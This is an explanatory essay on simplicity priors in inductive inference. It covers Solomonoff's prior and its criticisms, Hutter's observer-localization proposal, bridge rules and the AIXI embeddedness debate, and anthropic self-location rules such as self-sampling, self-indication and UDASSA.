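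Defenders reply that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. Every Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to every computable process, so the forecasts of any two will almost surely converge when the data come from such a process. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of machine. But the bound above still allows the robot nearly 700 more mistakes along the way if the machine adds 500 bits to the true program. Sterkenburg also reports that for any two of these priors, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

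No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, whichever machine defines it. Doing so would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually write x, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever do so. An argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computable predictor, however clever its design, can learn every computable pattern. Given any such predictor, one can build a string one bit at a time, always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most a half. The string is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

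A common response is to treat Solomonoff's method as a "gold standard" that practical methods approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives every n-bit beginning of a program a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. It competes well with any predictor that is both short and fast, but a 20-bit program runs about a million times slower than it would alone. Other approaches assign lower prior probability to hypotheses that take longer to compute.

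Approximation undermines the earlier defence, though. Sterkenburg relates an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that supporters of Solomonoff's method face a dilemma. They answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that all the priors converge, and the worry about computability by saying that we can use approximations. But two computable approximations might not converge, even on data from a computable process, because each misses some patterns and they may miss different ones. Someone who relies on approximations therefore needs another reason to prefer one machine to another.

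Closeness to the true prior does not guarantee accurate forecasts. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that, however small the average gap between an approximation and the true prior, the total squared error can grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment. The proof changes the forecasts only after histories that are very unlikely under the prior. These changes add almost nothing to the average gap, but in an environment where those histories are certain to occur, the learner encounters all of them. With an average gap of one millionth and an environment whose weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, the total squared error could be on the order of a million.

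Sterkenburg goes further and argues that the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior is nearly empty, because for any computable method, one can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. This seems a fair criticism of the general advice. It is a weaker objection to someone who fixes a machine in advance, but that person still has to defend the choice of machine.

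### Is the justification circular?

The convergence bound holds for a predictor that favours short programs, so it can look like a proof that Occam's razor leads to the truth. In the 2016 paper, Sterkenburg sets out the implied argument that a bias towards simplicity is reliable because Solomonoff's predictors have such a bias and are reliable in essentially every case.

He then applies a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. It concerns *effective* processes, those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. Every Solomonoff prior is a weighted average over all effective processes, with weights that are also effective, and every such average is the Solomonoff prior of some machine. Predicting with a Solomonoff prior therefore amounts to assuming that an effective process generates the data, and "reliable in essentially every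 case" means only reliable if that assumption is true. The argument is circular, and the same reasoning would vindicate any other countable collection of hypotheses on the assumption that it contained the truth.

The bound still holds, and it is useful because it covers every effective process, a much broader class than straight lines and parabolas.

Sterkenburg ended the 2016 paper with a more promising idea. Our methods of prediction plausibly must be effective, even if there is little reason to think that nature must be. Solomonoff's predictor might then be the best we can do, in the sense that it eventually predicts as well as any method we could use. By 2026 Sterkenburg had concluded that this fails too, because the predictor is not effective and so, by this standard, is not itself a method we could use. The prior M is effective, but each forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and the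 forecasts are not effective. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right forecast, but they may move up and down first, with no guarantee at any stage that they are getting closer.

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) raises the separate problem that almost any prior can pass for a simplicity prior. For a finite set of hypotheses, any prior that gives each one nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a prior based on description length in some code. One such code gives a hypothesis with probability P a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up to a whole number.

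Suppose someone assigns probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that uniform camera frames double the fine-structure constant, 0.3 to ordinary physics and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the camera produces random noise. A code can give these hypotheses the codewords 0, 10 and 1100, respectively. If each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625, all within a factor of two of the original probabilities. The doubling hypothesis has the shortest codeword, so it is the simplest of the three in this code.

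The need to cover infinitely many programs doesn't rule out such codes, because a universal machine can give any three hypotheses whatever short names its designer likes and still run everything else. The preference for ordinary physics must come from a reason to use one code rather than another. *The Wrong Razor* proposes replacing the shortest correct description with the weakest, roughly the one that commits to the least. Its proof that this is optimal assumes that new requirements are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arise makes no difference, and a critic of simplicity could question that as well.

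### Simplicity from where one stands

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity in the abstract could mean almost anything and replace it with accessibility. How accessible a piece of information is depends on what one already has. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, one could send every word, a compressed file, a download command or, if they know the play by heart, just its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a learner its *information vantage point*.

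Formally, the universal machine gets a second input, q, which it can read at any time. For an AI system, q might be a snapshot of its own storage and the web. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q writes an output beginning with x. A program can use the programming languages, textbooks and old data in q by pointing to them. This is also the proposed solution to the problem of choosing a universal machine, because if a learner has access to a more suitable language, the interpreter is already in q and a program needs only a pointer to use it.

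The main result, their Theorem 3, compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p. It measures performance by log loss. Each bit that arrives costs a predictor log₂(1/P), where P is the probability that the predictor gave it, and L is the total over the stream x. Then

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

The term I(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what q contains. It equals log₂(1/M^q(x)), which is roughly the program length of x for a learner with access to q, minus the same quantity for a learner who can also read p.

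The proof is short. A random program that can read p has some fixed chance of running the rival, so the prior with access to p has a log loss at most a constant worse than the rival's. Giving that prior access to q too worsens its log loss by at most another constant. The rest of the gap between M^q and the rival is what access to p adds, which is I(p : x).

Suppose a rival's code contains the next 1,000 bits that the camera will record, and those bits have no pattern. The rival can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits, because its code contains that much information about the stream. A rival whose code includes an enormous table of irrelevant random numbers gets no such advantage. An older bound, based on the length of the rival's program, would be useless for this second rival because its program is so long, whereas I(p : x), the information the program contains about the stream, is close to zero.

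Another theorem in the paper shows that a short procedure can't be expected to produce the missing information. If a procedure generates p from q, with or without random numbers, the average information that p contains about x can't exceed the procedure's length by more than a constant. Guessing the 1,000 bits would succeed about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no predictor we could realistically build will do much better than M^q, assuming that physical processes, including human engineering, are computable.

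This avoids the circularity because it assumes nothing about how the world generates the data. But the guarantee is weaker, because the theorem shows only that no accessible rival will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. A learner whose entire library was written in terms of grue and bleen would have the same guarantee, and might still expect blue emeralds. M^q is also incomputable, so the learner can only approximate the predictor that the guarantee covers.

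The robot's predictions also depend on whether its past is in q or in the stream. If a long run of zeros is in the stream, the robot's probability for a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run grows. If the robot instead stores the run in q and starts predicting afresh, its probability for a 1 never falls below some fixed positive level, however long the run was. The theorem then compares the robot with rivals on the new bits alone, and one of those rivals is a very short program that writes a 1.

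The theorem is also limited to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities near a half. A robot that must choose between turning left and turning right can't hedge this way. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if a predictor has to name each bit outright, Putnam's construction yields a stream on which it is wrong every time, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They suspect that such streams would not arise naturally, but a bound for this case has yet to be proved.

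Accessibility doesn't solve the problem of privilege. Few things are more accessible to a robot than its own latest camera frame, so a clause about its pixels still adds little complexity. A rival that uses ordinary physics without the clause can't outpredict M^q by much, because textbooks in q already contain that physics. But log loss is measured only on the bits the robot receives, and if it keeps its camera away from uniform surfaces, it never receives the bits that would refute the clause.

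## Simplicity measured over physical laws, and the cost of locating the observer

A prior over physical laws would give the robot's camera no special status, so the clause that doubles the fine-structure constant after a uniform frame would need the full 10,040 bits instead of 40. Measuring simplicity over laws also fits how physicists judge theories. They count a theory's equations and unexplained constants (the standard model has about 20 such constants), and they don't think less of a theory because it takes work to find the Earth in the universe it describes.

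### How a whole can be simpler than its parts

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, suggests that a program for the entire universe could be very short, and that most of the information the universe seems to contain, such as the position of every star and the shape of every rabbit, is only apparent. One of his comparisons is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture defined by a short rule. For each point c of the plane, treated as a complex number, start with z = 0 and repeatedly replace z with z² + c. The point belongs to the set if z stays bounded.

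Picking out one item from a simple collection can take more information than describing the collection. A typical number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many digits and no pattern, but a short program can work through all possible strings of digits in order.

Tegmark applies this to quantum mechanics. Suppose Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down. If the Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change, always holds, every outcome occurs, and the final state contains a version of Angélica for each of the 2ⁿ possible records. The final state follows from the starting state and the law, so describing it takes few extra bits. Describing the record one particular Angélica sees usually takes about n bits. Tegmark thinks the same thing happened on a cosmic scale when gravity amplified tiny quantum fluctuations into every possible arrangement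 of galaxies.

The argument works only if all the outcomes are real. If each measurement selects one outcome at random, the universe gains one bit of information per atom, as Tegmark acknowledges. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply from 2001, asks whether physics deals with the information in the whole or the apparent information in the part that observers see. The robot cannot easily ignore the apparent information, because its camera file comes from one part of the whole.

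### A short program that contains every universe

Write the binary numbers in order, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111 and so on, and join them into one string:

11011100101110111…

A short program can print every binary number in order by starting at 1, printing the number, adding one and repeating. Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in the output, since putting a 1 in front of any string makes it a binary number. A digital film of the whole history of the visible universe, detailed enough to show every particle, is a finite string, so the output contains it. The output also contains a film that matches this one until tonight, when the Sun vanishes.

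Hutter calls this the All-a-Carte universe and uses it to show what goes wrong when a theory only has to contain our world. If the counting program takes 100 bits and physics takes 16,000, law simplicity makes the counting program 2¹⁵⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as physics. No camera file could refute the counting program, because its output contains every possible file. It also makes no predictions. In the long run, all strings of a given length appear equally often in its output, so a 0 follows the robot's record in half the places it occurs and a 1 in the other half.

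The robot could avoid this by treating every place in a world as equally likely to be its own. Only about one place in 2ⁿ in the counting universe matches a given n-bit record, so the counting program would lose half its probability with each new bit. But this weighting penalises a world for how hard it is to find the robot there, and law simplicity was supposed to leave that penalty out.

Respectable science has repeatedly moved to larger models of the world, and the counting universe is an extreme case. Hutter describes a young child who thinks it is the centre of the world and later learns that it is one person among billions. Astronomers similarly moved the centre from the Earth to the Sun, then found that the Sun was one of a vast number of stars. Each larger world predicted more but raised a new question about why we are in this place and not another. Beyond some size, the predictions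 get worse. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that every black hole produces new universes with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists, but it predicts little about ours until someone specifies which universe is ours.

### Hutter's repair

Hutter's solution is to make every theory include directions to the observer. It has five steps.

1. Write a world program q, which contains the laws and starting conditions. Run it to get a universe u, coded as a string of bits.
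2. Write an observer program s, which reads u and outputs the observations o of one observer in it.
3. Reject any pair (q, s) whose output differs from the robot's actual record in even one bit.
4. Among the remaining pairs, choose the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).
5. Keep running that pair, and use its further output as the forecast.

In the counting universe, s has to specify where to look. A film of n bits first appears at a position that generally takes about n bits to write down, so s is about as long as the film. If s instead computed the position by simulating physics and searching for the result, it would have to contain all of physics, and the counting program would add 100 bits to the total without saving any. Hutter (2011) claims in *Observer localization in multiverse theories* that including the observer's location is necessary and sufficient to keep a theory of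 everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

Directions within an ordinary universe are short. To find the Sun, Hutter lists all the stars that have ever existed in order of their birth. With 10¹¹ galaxies of 10¹¹ stars each, and about three times as many stars over all of history as exist now, the Sun's place in the list takes

log₂(3 × 10²²) ≈ 75 bits.

Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33. Locating the observer takes 111 bits in total, or about fourteen typed characters.

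This total leaves out the code that recognises stars, planets and people in a universe made of particles. Hutter points out that one could give coordinates instead, though the address would be somewhat longer. Specifying one cubic metre of the visible universe and one second of its history takes roughly 330 bits. Most of s would probably be instructions for getting the camera's pixels from the atoms in that cubic metre.

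The number of bits needed to locate an observer grows only with the logarithm of the number of places, so a universe a thousand times larger adds about ten bits. A theory that posits such a universe has a shorter total description if its laws are just eleven bits shorter. Hutter uses this argument to justify large universes in which we occupy an unremarkable place. The counting universe fails because a particular n-bit history is one of roughly 2ⁿ numbers, so locating it takes about n bits, as many as the history itself.

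The same reasoning applies to *Boltzmann brains*, observers that form by chance in a hot gas, with false memories, and dissolve a moment later. Some cosmological models contain far more of them than ordinary observers, and some physicists reject those models because we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains. Ebtekar and colleagues, citing Hutter among others, argue instead that under a universal prior, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will consider themselves ordinary. Suppose the robot has a million bits of patternless memories. Only about one chance arrangement in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ would match them, so picking out a matching one takes about a million bits. An ordinary robot with the same memories has a far shorter address, because the laws produce its memories along with the events it remembers.

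Randomness needs its own term. For a theory that gives only probabilities, Hutter minimises

Length(Q) + Length(S) + log₂(1/P(o)),

where Q and S are the probabilistic versions of the two programs and P(o) is the probability they give to the actual record. A coin-toss theory of the first million binary digits of π has a very short Q, but its last term is a million bits. The theory that the digits are those of π needs a slightly longer program, and its last term is zero.

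This formula gives a different result for Angélica's atoms. If each measurement has one random outcome, her record adds n bits to the last term. If every outcome occurs, the last term can be zero, but S needs n bits to specify which Angélica is the observer. Both totals include the n bits, so neither interpretation gains an advantage from them. Under law simplicity, the version in which every outcome occurs would avoid the n bits. After a thousand measurements, it would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the random version, although the two agree about every experiment Angélica has done.

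### The Earth-centred and Sun-centred models

Hutter's historical test uses the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the record. The Sun-centred model has a simpler q but needs a longer s. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, it would win when

Length(q_Earth) − Length(q_Sun) > Length(s_Sun) − Length(s_Earth).

Neither model was perfect, so Hutter adds to each one a list of corrections that turns its output into the actual tables. The lengths below are invented to show how the comparison works.

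| Part of the theory | Earth-centred | Sun-centred |
|---|---|---|
| World program q | 3,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Observer program s | 200 bits | 700 bits |
| Corrections | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Total | 15,200 bits | 4,700 bits |

Copernicus's original model was no more accurate than the Earth-centred one, so the corrections would have been about equally long for both. With these figures, his total description would have been 500 bits shorter because his q was simpler. Johannes Kepler's refinements, which included elliptical orbits, later made the Sun-centred model more accurate than any Earth-centred one. Greater accuracy shortens the corrections, and this reduction grows with the number of observations until it outweighs any fixed difference in length between the programs.

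### Which events are the data?

The robot needs more than an address to identify which physical events are its observations. The cubic metre around the camera contains a great many atoms, and the physical laws do not determine which of them count as data. Someone has to specify which voltages matter, in what order to read them, and whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0. These instructions, called the bridge rule, are part of s.

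*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger's write-up of ideas from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary agent called Cai that experiences colours in groups of four. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of white, grey and black tiles, and that each group shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Bensinger offers two hypotheses that fit everything Cai has seen.

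| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Bridge rule | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis B has simpler laws than A but a more complex bridge rule. Law simplicity therefore favours B, and Cai should expect magenta as the second of the next four colours. If the laws and bridge rule are measured by their combined length, B is favoured only if the exception in its bridge rule takes fewer bits than the exceptions in A's laws. It probably does here, but a longer list of exceptions in the bridge rule could reverse the result.

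Bensinger warns against penalizing complexity too lightly in either the physical hypothesis or the bridge rules. If bridge rules can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some part of a complex experience. As with the counting universe, the bridge rules would then account for the experience rather than the physics. If bridge rules have to be extremely simple, an agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, so the robot would decide that it lives in a camera file.

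Programmers could try to avoid the problem by building in one fixed bridge rule. Bensinger objects that they don't know for certain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, and that the connection may change when someone alters the AI's hardware. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, he considers dropping bridge rules altogether, but an agent needs something to connect incoming data to the expectations it should revise. Without that connection, Cai would collect its colours and never learn from them. He also admits that separating physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses is risky, since we might give one kind the wrong complexity penalty relative to the other.

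### The dispute over AIXI

Bensinger mainly criticises AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed. AIXI predicts its inputs with a Solomonoff prior and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Each hypothesis is a program that receives AIXI's actions and returns AIXI's next observation and reward. Bensinger argues that this builds in a single rigid bridge rule, under which the environment affects AIXI only by sending it bits. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that its own reasoning is a physical process that an accident could damage or an engineer could improve.

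Bensinger's best-known example is an AIXI robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. A person can work out that the anvil would end their observations. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would, even if its hypotheses included programs that stop, because the instruction to stop takes extra bits and nothing in AIXI's past would favour including it. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue that followed, adds that AIXI could learn to predict a sensor aimed at its own memory chips but would still assume that its future actions will result from intact memories.

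Bensinger published replies from three anonymous AIXI specialists. One saw no real difference between dying and forever receiving the same "black" observation and the same reward, which AIXI can certainly predict. On this view, if damage makes the robot move its right arm when AIXI chooses the left, that is just another computable environment for AIXI to learn. The specialist conceded that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but thought people can't either. Another specialist said AIXI does consider programs that halt, and suspected that suitable experience could make it almost certain that it would die at a given time, though this still needed a formal proof or disproof. The same specialist compared AIXI to a child who starts with a first-person view of the world and gradually finds a third-person one more useful.

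The specialists seem right that AIXI can learn a great deal about its own body. A hypothesis made of q and s can simulate the robot's circuits, and its s is a bridge rule that AIXI can revise as evidence comes in. But Bensinger's worry about death still applies, because two versions of s can agree on every observation until the anvil lands and then differ. One might stop, while the other keeps reading meaningless bits from the wreckage. While the robot is still running, none of its observations favour either version, so what it expects to happen next depends on which version is shorter.

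Hutter has since worked on the problem himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a video game player who affects the game only by pressing buttons. They study a variant that treats its own actions as part of the string it must explain. In one test environment, the agent observes only a reward that copies its last action. For some deliberately awkward sequences of actions, the variant's predictions never converge on this rule. A small correction that makes the predicted probabilities for each step add up to one guarantees that the variant will learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose such sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a different class of models to define an agent whose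 hypotheses can include agents like itself.

### How the two measures are related

The specialists' reply depends on a simple fact about program length. Take any world program q and observer program s that together produce the record o. A third program can combine them. It starts s, and whenever s asks for a part of the universe that q has not yet written, it runs q until that part appears. The combined program outputs o, so the shortest program for o can't be longer than this one. Writing K(o) for the length of that shortest program,

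K(o) ≤ Length(q) + Length(s) + c.

The constant c is the length of the instructions for running the two programs together. It depends on the universal machine but not on q, s or o.

Observation simplicity therefore includes every hypothesis that consists of laws, a location and a bridge rule. Nobody has to tell the robot to think about physics, because once its record is long enough, a program that simulates the world will be far shorter than one that stores the record verbatim.

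The inequality also has a converse. Let q be the shortest program for the camera file and s a short instruction to copy its input. This pair meets all of Hutter's conditions, so the best pair is at most a constant longer than K(o). Choosing the pair with the smallest combined length is therefore observation simplicity with the program divided into two parts, and the rule does not require q to describe a world. A q that generates the camera file directly can again include the clause about uniform frames. Hutter tentatively suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence that an objective world exists.

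*Law without law* (2017) goes further and assumes only observers' states and the probabilities of what they will experience next. It argues that observers should then expect to find a simple, computable external world that evolves in time and seems to have had a beginning. If this is right, a learner with a prior over observations can arrive at physical laws without anyone building them in, though it may still give its own sensors a special role in them.

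The same kind of combination occurs with a program that runs every possible program in turn and so generates every computable universe. This program probably ranks above our physics on law simplicity, since it is easy to write. But its s must specify which universe to read, which it does by including q. Hutter shows that the total is only a constant longer than Length(q) + Length(s). The robot's forecasts would therefore be much the same whether it believed in one universe or in all the computable ones.

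Hutter's defence of Occam's razor gives a reason to penalise a bit of location as much as a bit of law. Suppose that every program up to a very large length L is equally likely. A program of length l can have any unused bits added to its end, so it has about 2^(L−l) longer versions that do the same thing. Each additional necessary bit halves the number of versions, whether it describes a force of nature or the position of a planet. Hutter works this out only for an observer who sees the entire universe, but the counting is the same for a program that contains both q and s. The argument assumes that a random draw of programs is the right way to think about which world we are in.

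Someone who rejects that assumption can penalize laws and bridge rules differently, or limit the bridge rule by something other than length, such as computing time. If a bit in the bridge rule carries half the penalty of a bit in the laws, moving a 100-bit complication from the laws to the bridge rule reduces the total penalty by as much as removing 50 bits from the laws. Separate penalties also require a definition of what counts as a world, or the robot can put its whole camera file in whichever part has the lower penalty.

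| Scheme | What adds to a hypothesis's complexity | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Total length for the observations | Everything needed to produce the record, including any laws, location and bridge rule | Using the bridge rule a second time inside the laws, so clauses about the learner's own sensors are cheap |
| Laws only | Laws and starting conditions | The location and the bridge rule, however long, so the counting universe beats physics |
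| Laws and bridge rule priced separately | Laws at one rate, and the location and bridge rule at another | Nothing entirely, but complexity moved to the part with the lower rate gets a discount |

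## Which observer am I? Self-location under each measure

Law simplicity gives every possible world a probability, but a learner also has to work out where in a world it is. Suppose a world contains two robots with identical records, one about to see a red light and the other a blue one. Even a robot that knew the laws and entire history of this world couldn't predict which colour it would see. It would also need a rule for *self-location*, which divides a world's probability among the observers the robot might be.

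Observation simplicity already includes a rule for locating the observer, because a program that outputs the camera file must specify how to find the camera. Someone who measures simplicity over laws has to add a rule separately. The two best-known candidates both count observers.

### Counting observers

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, you reason as if you were a random sample from your *reference class*, the set of observers you could have been. In the procedure given in Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), each world keeps its ordinary probability, and within each world every member of the reference class is equally likely to be you.

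Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also treat your own existence as evidence that there are many observers. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes Bostrom's version, which favours, other things equal, "hypotheses according to which many observers exist". You apply it by multiplying each world's probability by its number of observers.

Suppose physicists have narrowed cosmology down to two theories that seem equally likely. In the small theory 10 billion observers ever live, and in the large theory 10²² do, a trillion times as many. All of them have the same evidence about physics, and they are numbered in order of birth. You don't know your number at first, then you learn that it is 7 billion. An observer picked at random would have that number with probability 1 in 10¹⁰ under the small theory and 1 in 10²² under the large one, so learning it shifts the odds a trillionfold towards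 the small theory.

| Assumption | Odds, large to small, before you learn your number | Odds after you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 1 to a trillion |
| Self-indication | A trillion to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Bostrom's objection to self-indication concerns the first column. He imagines physicists preparing an experiment that will decide between the theories. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the large theory is already a trillion times as probable. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) adds that someone who reasons this way would favour absurdly large universes before making any observations.

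Some people side with the philosopher. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends the conclusion as long as the theories are about equally likely before anyone counts their observers. A low enough prior for the large theory would cancel the advantage it gets from having more observers. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) remarks that the conclusion may be reasonable on some versions of the story. For example, if there were as many small universes as large ones, nearly all observers would live in large ones. But the physicists are asking which theory is true of the only universe there is, and it's hard to believe that they could settle this by noting that they exist.

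Self-sampling has a problem in the second column. If the two theories are instead two futures for humanity, one in which people soon die out and one in which they fill the galaxy, your place in the order of births becomes strong evidence for early extinction, whatever you know about wars or asteroids. This is the *doomsday argument*, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. *The Noonday Argument* points out that it is also presumptuous, in the opposite direction. Self-indication would cancel the doomsday argument, as the table shows, but in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* Ćirković finds the arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive and concludes that opponents of the doomsday argument need a different objection.

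Bostrom looks for one in the reference class. In a thought experiment from *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book, a machine tosses a fair coin. After heads it creates a black-bearded person and a white-bearded person in separate rooms, and after tails only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with a light and a mirror. Bostrom divides their lives into *observer-moments*, brief stretches of one observer's experience, which here can last an hour each.

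Suppose you have just seen that your beard is black. If all observer-moments belong to one reference class, half of them match yours after tails but only a quarter do after heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the class contains only observer-moments that know what you know, all of them match yours after either result, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 and the doomsday shift disappears.

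A reference class can also be too narrow. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* stresses that any solution to the doomsday argument must leave us able to learn from experiments even if freak observers are possible. In a big enough universe, every possible instrument reading appears to somebody by chance. If your class contains only people who saw exactly what you saw, all theories of such universes give your reading a probability of one, and no reading can count against any of them. So somebody has to choose a class of the right width, and the laws of physics don't help with that choice.

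### Weighting observers by the length of their description

One can weight observers instead of counting them. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* sets out a way to do this, based on ideas from Wei Dai and others. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney applies the universal distribution, a form of the Solomonoff prior, to observer-moments, so that those with shorter programs get higher weights. He concludes that your present observer-moment is more likely to be one with a high weight.

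Suppose it takes 40 bits to specify one observer-moment, including the laws and the address, and 50 bits to specify another. (Real ones would take far more.) You are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to be experiencing the first. The probabilities of copies add, so if the world contained 1,024 copies of the second, each with its own 50-bit description, you would be as likely to be experiencing one of them as the first.

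The weights also work in infinite worlds, where observers can't all have equal probability. Imagine identical robots in an endless row of numbered rooms. A standard code for whole numbers uses one bit for room 1, three bits each for rooms 2 and 3, five bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. Room 1 then gets half the probability, rooms 2 and 3 share a quarter, rooms 4 to 7 share an eighth, and the total is exactly one. All the rooms after the millionth together have only about a millionth of the probability. A theory with infinitely many rooms therefore gains almost nothing over a theory with a million, so the presumptuous philosopher's argument for the larger world fails.

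Finney also assumes that only information patterns exist, and that universes, programs and observers are all such patterns. The arithmetic works equally well if one keeps ordinary physical objects and treats the weights as a prior over where one is. The Solomonoff prior already implies such a prior if the shortest programs for our observations simulate a world and then locate us in it, as Finney strongly suspects they do.

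### What is wrong with the weights

Critics find the unequal weights hard to accept. The robots in rooms 1 and 2 are equally real and have identical experiences, yet each is supposed to think it is four times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2. It's difficult to see what the length of a room number has to do with where a robot should expect to be. The weights also lead the robots to accept bets that lose money overall. If each is offered a bet that pays $1 if it is in room 1 and costs $2 if it is in room 2, each expects to gain 40 cents and accepts, but together they lose $1 every time.

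A defender can reply that nobody's real address is a room number, and that the weights in ordinary cases might be almost equal. But in an infinite world the weights can't all be equal, because equal weights wouldn't add up to one. Making them more equal also brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem, because the more slowly the weights fall, the more a theory gains from having extra observers.

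Another defence is to treat the weights as how much one cares about each observer rather than as probabilities. This removes the puzzle about what the robots should believe, but it means caring four times as much about one robot as about another because of the numbers on their doors.

A more practical difficulty is that the answers depend on what the shortest addresses look like, which nobody knows. Comparing the two cosmological theories under three kinds of address shows how much the address matters, assuming the theories' laws are equally long.

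| Address | Odds, large to small, before you learn your number | Odds after you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-bit label for every observer in either theory | A trillion to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A random pick from the theory's own observers (about 33 bits in the small theory and 73 in the large) | 1 to 1 | 1 to a trillion |
| The birth number, in the code used for the rooms | Barely above 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

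The 80-bit labels reproduce self-indication, and the random pick reproduces self-sampling. Only the birth numbers avoid both the presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument. The true weights come from every program that outputs the observer-moment, with the shortest contributing most, and no one can work out which those are. One can guess and average over the guesses, but then the guesses determine the weights, which the rule was supposed to do. I think this is the most damaging objection in practice, although it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

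An observer's weight can also depend on the hardware it runs on. If a mind runs on a computer whose circuits are two atoms thick, one can describe it by pointing to either layer, so it has two descriptions and twice the weight of the same mind on a computer one atom thick. Some supporters see this as an advantage. If someone slices the thick computer into two thin ones, the total weight stays the same, and nobody has to say at what instant one observer became two. But it also seems to follow that a simulated person should give up a good deal to avoid having their circuits thinned, although they would never notice the difference. Dai asked whether such a person should really be indifferent between thinner circuits and a coin toss that might end the simulation.

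One reply is that the address might be a short program that finds the computer early on and follows it through time, instead of a fixed set of coordinates. Such a program would need no extra bits if the circuits got thinner. If the computer split, the program would need one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half would get half the weight. This is a more sensible result, provided the shortest address works this way.

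Dai, who has since rejected the rule, raised a different problem. People want to know what will happen to them, and weights on separate observer-moments don't determine which moments follow which. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. There will then be three of you, all with equal weight. You might expect to end up as the original with probability 1/3, because there are three people, or 1/2, because today's copying has two outcomes and tomorrow's doesn't involve the original. The weights don't determine which answer is right. A strict supporter would answer that there is no fact about which of them will be you, and that you should choose actions by the weights of all the observer-moments they affect. That is consistent, but a robot that has to predict its next camera frame needs probabilities for what comes next. The Solomonoff prior over a growing stream provides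 them, because each longer string continues a particular shorter one. Finney's version loses these forecasts because it cuts the stream into separate moments.

### Random bits

*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that a preference for simple observations conflicts with quantum mechanics. If someone has watched a million tosses of a quantum coin and found no pattern, physics gives every sequence of the next thousand tosses the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a universal prior gives a thousand heads a higher probability than a typical sequence, because it is a far simpler continuation. Real quantum coins pass every known test of randomness and show no bias towards simple results.

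The reply is that a simple process can have complicated results, as when the short program copies random input. In Finney's terms, a particular jumble of a thousand bits has a tiny weight, but there are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ jumbles, and their combined weight is large. Markus Müller gives the same answer in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026). On this view, one should expect a typical outcome of a simple random process, and typical outcomes are complex.

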